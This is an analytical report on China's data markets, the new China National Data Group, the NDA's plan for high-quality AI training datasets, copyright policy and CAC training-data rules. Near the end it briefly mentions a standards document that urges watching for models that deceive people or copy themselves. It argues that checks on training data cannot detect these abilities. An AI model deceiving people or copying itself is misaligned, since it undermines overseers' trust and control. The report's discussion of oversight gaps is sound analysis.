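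Skeptics' doubts about exchanges as places to trade data are well founded. Their case against data markets in general is weaker, because direct deals are also a market. According to the NDA, trade outside the exchanges was worth roughly 130 billion yuan in 2024, up about 20% in a year.

Direct trade also has faults. In 2022 the market regulator found that CNKI, the dominant database of Chinese academic papers, had been abusing its position since 2014. Prices and volumes are also hard to see. CAICT cites Geovis, a satellite-imagery company that had listed products on five exchanges but recorded zero under "data resources" in its accounts. Better disclosure might help buyers more than moving their deals onto an exchange.

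### China National Data Group

On 20 October 2026 the government launched China National Data Group in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. It is the hundredth company under direct central control. China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026) describes the company's business as developing and using data resources. The company also plans to connect data infrastructure and conduct research.

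It has 30 billion yuan of registered capital. Stokols (2026), in *China's National Data Group 国家数据集团*, lists the shareholders:

- the central government's state-asset regulator, with 20%
- the three state telecoms operators, with 15% each
- the two national power grid companies, with 12.5% each
- Xiong'an's state investment group, with 10%

Zhang Xianghong, a member of the national expert committee on data, told Yicai that the NDA would design the rules while the group handled market operations. He expects it to give more companies access to valuable data at lower cost. Science and Technology Daily argued that China already had a regulator, a standards committee and more than 100 local data groups but lacked a national operator. Stokols sees the new company as an attempt to consolidate those local groups and the exchanges, which some observers consider ineffective.

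In practice, rule-making and business are less clearly separated. The group's general manager, Chen Ronghui, was a deputy head of the NDA and had earlier run Fujian's data group. Its chairman, Jian Qin, came from China Unicom, as did Liu Liehong. Li Jin also wants the new company to help unify standards, rules and procedures, which could let it shape the terms on which its competitors work.

Under the group's plans, the state would both build a data market and supply data itself. Connecting separate data systems would help other sellers. But the group also promises to provide datasets and text collections for AI developers, according to Xinhua. The telecoms and power companies that own most of the group hold enormous amounts of data. Some local officials would like to supply more. Liu Yonggang, who heads the data bureau in Zhangjiakou, hopes that valuable local public data can reach users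 through a national platform. On this evidence, the group looks more like a large state supplier that will also build infrastructure than a neutral marketplace.

The national group's effect on the market depends largely on arrangements that the government has yet to announce. The Beijing News noted at the launch that official statements did not specify how the national and local groups would divide the work, or say that any would merge. The national group could widen the market if private companies can get the same data as its shareholders on the same terms, and can sell their own products through its systems. If it mainly buys data from its shareholders and sells the results to other state companies, trading volumes will rise, but private businesses will gain no customers or suppliers.

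## What the dataset plans mean for AI training data and its oversight

China National Data Group hopes to supply AI developers, and the NDA already has a separate programme for getting data to them. The programme centres on the "high-quality dataset", the NDA's term for data processed so that developers can use it directly to build and train AI models.

At the 2026 summit, the NDA held a two-hour session on these datasets on the afternoon of 29 April, the summit's opening day. China Telecom, China Electronics and a national data research institute organised it. The summit handbook lists speeches, a round table and a launch ceremony, but does not name what was to be launched. It was most likely the national dataset management system. *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, reports that the system began a trial at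 the summit that day.

The policy behind the session was still a draft. The NDA had published its *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) on 15 April and given the public a week to comment. It released the final text, *关于推进行业高质量数据集建设行动的实施方案* (2026), on 8 June.

### What the industry dataset plan contains

Under the plan, China should have "a number of" datasets proven in use by the end of 2028. The target includes no figure, so almost any outcome could meet it.

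The plan's supply measures cover 19 fields, from farming to public security, and five newer areas such as self-driving vehicles and robotics. They rely heavily on "chain leaders", the dominant companies in a supply chain, which are to build datasets with their suppliers and open them to smaller firms. The NDA had already tried this in 2025, when it and 26 ministries picked 72 chain leaders for 140 dataset projects, according to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025).

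Robotics shows why the government thinks developers need help. A language model can learn from text that people have already written, but few people have recorded how much force a hand uses to pick up an egg. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree Robotics, said at the summit that AI already works well where there is enough good data, and that humanoid robots lack such data, according to Xinhua's *China explores, develops better datasets for smarter digital future* (2026). The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), a list of datasets that developers want, gives an idea of the work involved. One entry is for recordings from a robot gripper with depth readings, images, force feedback, timestamps and labels for mistakes. Another specifies 99% accurate labels and blurred faces.

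Labelling means adding information that a model can learn from, such as the outline of a tumour on a scan. The plan encourages companies to have software label the data and people correct it, or people label it and software correct it. It also allows one model to label and another to check, which is cheaper but risky if both models make the same mistakes. For harder material, the NDA wants certified experts. At a meeting in Xiamen in November 2026, it described a move from simple labels to "process labelling", People's Daily reported. For example, a radiologist might record the reasoning behind a diagnosis as well as the diagnosis.

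To evaluate datasets, the plan combines checks on the data with feedback from models that use it. Testers are to follow common standards so that the result of one test is accepted nationwide. Hoffman describes technical standards from August 2025 under which a good dataset is large, secure, effective and widely used, and has a "correct" viewpoint.

The management system is meant to be "physically distributed, logically centralised", meaning that a hospital or factory keeps its data and the national system holds a catalogue entry. Suppliers can publish and evaluate datasets in the national system, users can search for them, and officials can monitor what is being built. The plan also calls for records covering a dataset's whole life, from collection to audit.

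Many developers are used to getting data free, a problem the pricing measures are meant to address. Government departments, state firms and AI companies are to put data purchases in their budgets and set an example, according to Securities Times' *国家数据局出手 六大行动给AI装上“优质数据引擎”* (2026). Sellers could offer subscriptions or custom datasets, or trade data for other data or model access.

The plan also proposes "token trading". A token is a small unit of text or other input that a large model processes. Eastmoney's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12万个* (2026) reports that the NDA's deputy head, Yu Ying, repeated the proposal in July. The plan does not explain how the trading would work. A seller might charge for each token it delivers, or take a share of the fee for each token a model processes. Either would give buyers a common unit, which data markets lack, but tokens measure length rather than value. For example,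 ten near-identical editions of a repair manual contain about ten times as many tokens as one edition but add little to what a model can learn from it.

### What happened to fair use

The biggest change between the draft and the final text concerns copyright. The draft would have widened fair use, which allows people to use protected works in some circumstances without permission or payment.

| Subject | Draft, April 2026 | Final text, June 2026 |
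|---|---|---|
| Copyright | "Appropriately expand" fair use | Orderly use of copyrighted works in training, with better rules on licensing and revenue sharing |
| Oversight of training | Explore flexible regulation | Improve the rules on using data |
| Fields covered | 18 | 19, with social credit added |
| Labelling zones | Warns regions against copying one another | Omits the warning |
| Standards | Develop, test and apply them | Also cite them in public procurement and tenders |

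Trivium China's *NDA’s sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) took the plan's revision as a sign that the authorities were struggling with intellectual property in AI data. That seems right, though intellectual property is also outside the NDA's own field. *2026 年知识产权强国建设推进计划* (2026), the government's annual work plan on intellectual property, assigns the Party's propaganda department and the justice ministry to revise the copyright regulations.

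The change has no immediate legal effect for model developers. The NDA cannot amend the Copyright Law, so the draft would not have protected a company that trained on novels without a licence, and the final text does not create a new offence. Such training already carried legal risk, and the lawyers Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026) wrote in April that courts may well find that loading protected works into a training set infringes the right of reproduction. The change did alter the policy signal, giving companies that had hoped for a free exemption more reason to budget for licences.

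That signal lasted about three months. In September, the National Copyright Administration published a plan for 2026–2030 that proposes a fair-use system for AI training data, according to CADE's *China sets out copyright plan for 2026–2030 with AI training rules* (2026). The idea has therefore returned, this time in a proposal from the agency responsible for copyright. Developers would be unwise to rely on it until legislators or courts settle its terms.

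### What the dataset counts measure

The NDA's totals have grown quickly:

| Date | Datasets | Volume (petabytes) | Average size (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Over 35,000 | Over 400 | About 11 |
| December 2025 | Over 100,000 | Over 890 | About 9 |
| June 2026 | About 120,000 | Over 1,565 | About 13 |
| August 2026 | Over 126,000 | Over 1,815 | About 14 |

The 2025 figures come from Hoffman and Gao. The 2026 figures come from Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) and ITHome's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超 12.6 万个，总体量超 1815PB* (2026). All four pairs originally came from the NDA.

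In late 2025 the number of datasets nearly tripled and their average size fell. In the first eight months of 2026 the number rose by about a quarter while the total volume doubled. Most of the growth in volume came after March. JRJ's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12.6万个，总体量超1815PB* (2026) reports that the volume in August was more than 89% higher than at the end of March, which implies a March total of about 960 petabytes. Volume therefore grew by roughly 8% in the first quarter and 63% in the second.

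Video and robot recordings could explain much of this growth, because they take up far more space than text. After the national system opened in April, suppliers may also have reported data they already had. The growth would still be real, but total volume is a poor measure of what developers can now do, because a petabyte of warehouse video is not worth as much as a petabyte of medical records. The NDA has moved towards this view. At the Xiamen meeting, it said that AI companies had stopped asking whether data existed and now asked whether it was the right data and good enough.

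JRJ reports that the national system had published just over 1,700 of the datasets by August, or about 1.3% of the total. JRJ labels its article as AI-generated, so that number needs better confirmation. If it is roughly right, people searching the national catalogue still can't find most of the datasets.

### Do the datasets improve models?

The NDA's definition requires a high-quality dataset to "effectively" improve a model's performance, but the announcements do not include the number of datasets, out of the 126,000, that anyone has tested on a model.

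The evidence so far mostly describes activity. Gao reports that the seven cities piloting data labelling had helped develop 260 models by the end of 2025. By June 2026 they employed about 140,000 people in labelling, according to Xinhua. The NDA also named 104 exemplary datasets in August 2025. The Jiangsu government's *Four Projects from Jiangsu Make the List of National Exemplary High-quality Dataset* (2025) describes some of them, including one for power-station inspection and one of public credit files. These uses are plausible, but the list does not compare results with and without the data.

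One company at the summit, Bamai Technology, said its traditional Chinese medicine model, which learned from senior doctors at 12 hospitals, was 83.45% accurate. Xinhua's report gives no comparison score for an earlier model or one trained on other data. It also quotes Fan Chong, a partner in the company, as saying that practitioners diagnose by inconsistent criteria. That makes it unclear what "accurate" means here.

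A developer could run a better test without much difficulty by training two copies of a model in the same way, adding the dataset to only one, and trying both on problems absent from their training data. The plan's "model application feedback" could produce such evidence if the NDA published failures as well as successes.

### Exabytes and tokens

At the summit, officials said China had used 199.48 exabytes of data for AI training and inference in 2025. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes, and inference means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Inference accounted for 101.34 exabytes, exceeding training for the first time, according to the Fujian government (2026).

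That leaves about 98 exabytes for training, roughly 110 times the volume of all the high-quality datasets at the end of 2025. Developers also train on private collections and web pages, which explains part of the gap. But "used" refers to use over a period, and the same file may be counted each time someone trains on it. The summit report does not define the measure, so the 98 exabytes cannot be taken as the amount of distinct training data.

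Token figures have the same limitation. Liu Liehong said that daily use had risen from just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end of the year and 140 trillion by March 2026. This is good evidence that people and companies are using AI much more, but not that there is more training data. If a lawyer asks ten questions about a 50,000-token contract and the software resends the contract each time, the model processes half a million tokens from a single contract.

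The two measures also cover different things. At about four bytes of text per token, even 100 trillion tokens a day for a year would come to about 0.15 exabytes. Nearly all of the 101 exabytes for inference must therefore be either something other than plain text, such as video, or data that the NDA counted more than once.

### The rules that bind developers

The main binding rules on AI training data come from the CAC's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, while the NDA's plan does not set a test that a model must pass. Under the measures, companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China must use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take steps to make the data more accurate and diverse. If regulators inspect a service, the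 provider must explain where its training data came from, how much there is and how it was labelled.

The measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. This is a large gap for the NDA's programme because many industry models will run inside factories, power companies and banks.

TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, included numerical thresholds. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Both are formally voluntary, but companies use such standards to show the CAC that a service is safe enough to launch. The example below uses the 2024 thresholds, and a developer today would need to check them against the newer standard.

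Suppose a company is building a public chatbot and wants a corpus of 10 million passages.

1. It samples a web forum before collecting anything and finds illegal or harmful content in 7% of posts. The limit is 5%, so it must leave the forum out.
2. A second forum has 3%. The company may collect it, but has to check again afterwards.
3. Reviewers read 4,000 random passages from the finished corpus, the minimum for a manual check. They reject 120. The pass rate is 97%, above the required 96%.
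4. Software then checks a million passages, the minimum 10% of the corpus, and flags 30,000. The pass rate is again 97%, but this check requires 98%, so the corpus fails.
5. The company removes the worst material and repeats both checks. Reviewers reject 100 passages and software flags 15,000, so the corpus passes on content.
6. The corpus also includes 2,000 novels that the company copied without permission. Their content is acceptable, but the copyright problem remains, and the company should license or remove them.

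The reviewers look for 31 listed risks, most of them in four groups: content that goes against "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of other people's rights. The NDA's dataset standards, as Hoffman quotes them, forbid the same four. A dataset that meets these standards should therefore pass a CAC review more easily, although the plan does not exempt it from one.

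### Easier to inspect, but for whom?

Supporters of the plan expect better records to make data easier to manage, and its final text promises data that is "manageable, controllable and traceable". *面向数据集建设的平台工具体系与落地实践研究* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at China Telecom and CAICT, makes a practical case for this by proposing company platforms that evaluate datasets and track each version. If a medical chatbot began repeating patients' names, such records could help its developer find the faulty dataset and other models trained on it.

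This is a real benefit, and few developers anywhere tell the public much about their training data. But a catalogue of datasets does not by itself record which models used them. It may also miss the web pages and private collections that large developers gather. The standards rate specialist data from organisations' internal systems as highly sensitive, so outsiders are least likely to see the data that the NDA considers most valuable for industry.

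Hoffman sees the same system mainly as a means of state control. Exchanges verify their participants and log transactions, and the Data Security Law requires them to give data to the police and state security bodies on demand. The requirement for a "correct" viewpoint makes political control part of the definition of quality. Hoffman also expects the datasets to strengthen policing and the social credit system, and the addition of social credit to the final plan supports this reading.

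Hoffman writes that the national system is intended to aggregate data from across government, but the plan describes linked catalogues and information on supply and demand. A shared catalogue helps officials find and request data, but it is not a central store. The broader argument still holds, because the plan provides records for officials and contains little about access for independent researchers or the public.

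The NDA promotes datasets, announces how many there are, and oversees the system that lists and evaluates them. These combined roles give it an incentive to accept weak datasets. Outside testers with the right to publish poor results would help.

Even excellent checks on training data would reveal little about whether a model is dangerous. A corpus of lawful chemistry papers and computer code could pass every test in the example above, and a model trained on it might still help someone make a weapon or break into a network. A model's abilities also depend on its size, training method and tools, so assessing them requires testing the model itself. The 2024 technical document urged providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but its thresholds for training data do not measure any of these abilities.

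The NDA's plan does not deal with them either. Its ethics clause covers illegal collection, sensitive data, bias and fair access. Elsewhere, the plan calls for datasets that teach AI agents to plan complex tasks, reason through many steps and carry out decisions, but it does not call for safety tests of the resulting agents.

No session title in the 2026 summit schedule mentions dangerous capabilities. The closest match is the forum on AI agents. Speakers may have raised the subject there, but the handbook gives only the forum's format and its theme, "intelligence leads, ecosystem governs together". Liu's reported remarks at the opening were about how fast AI use was growing.
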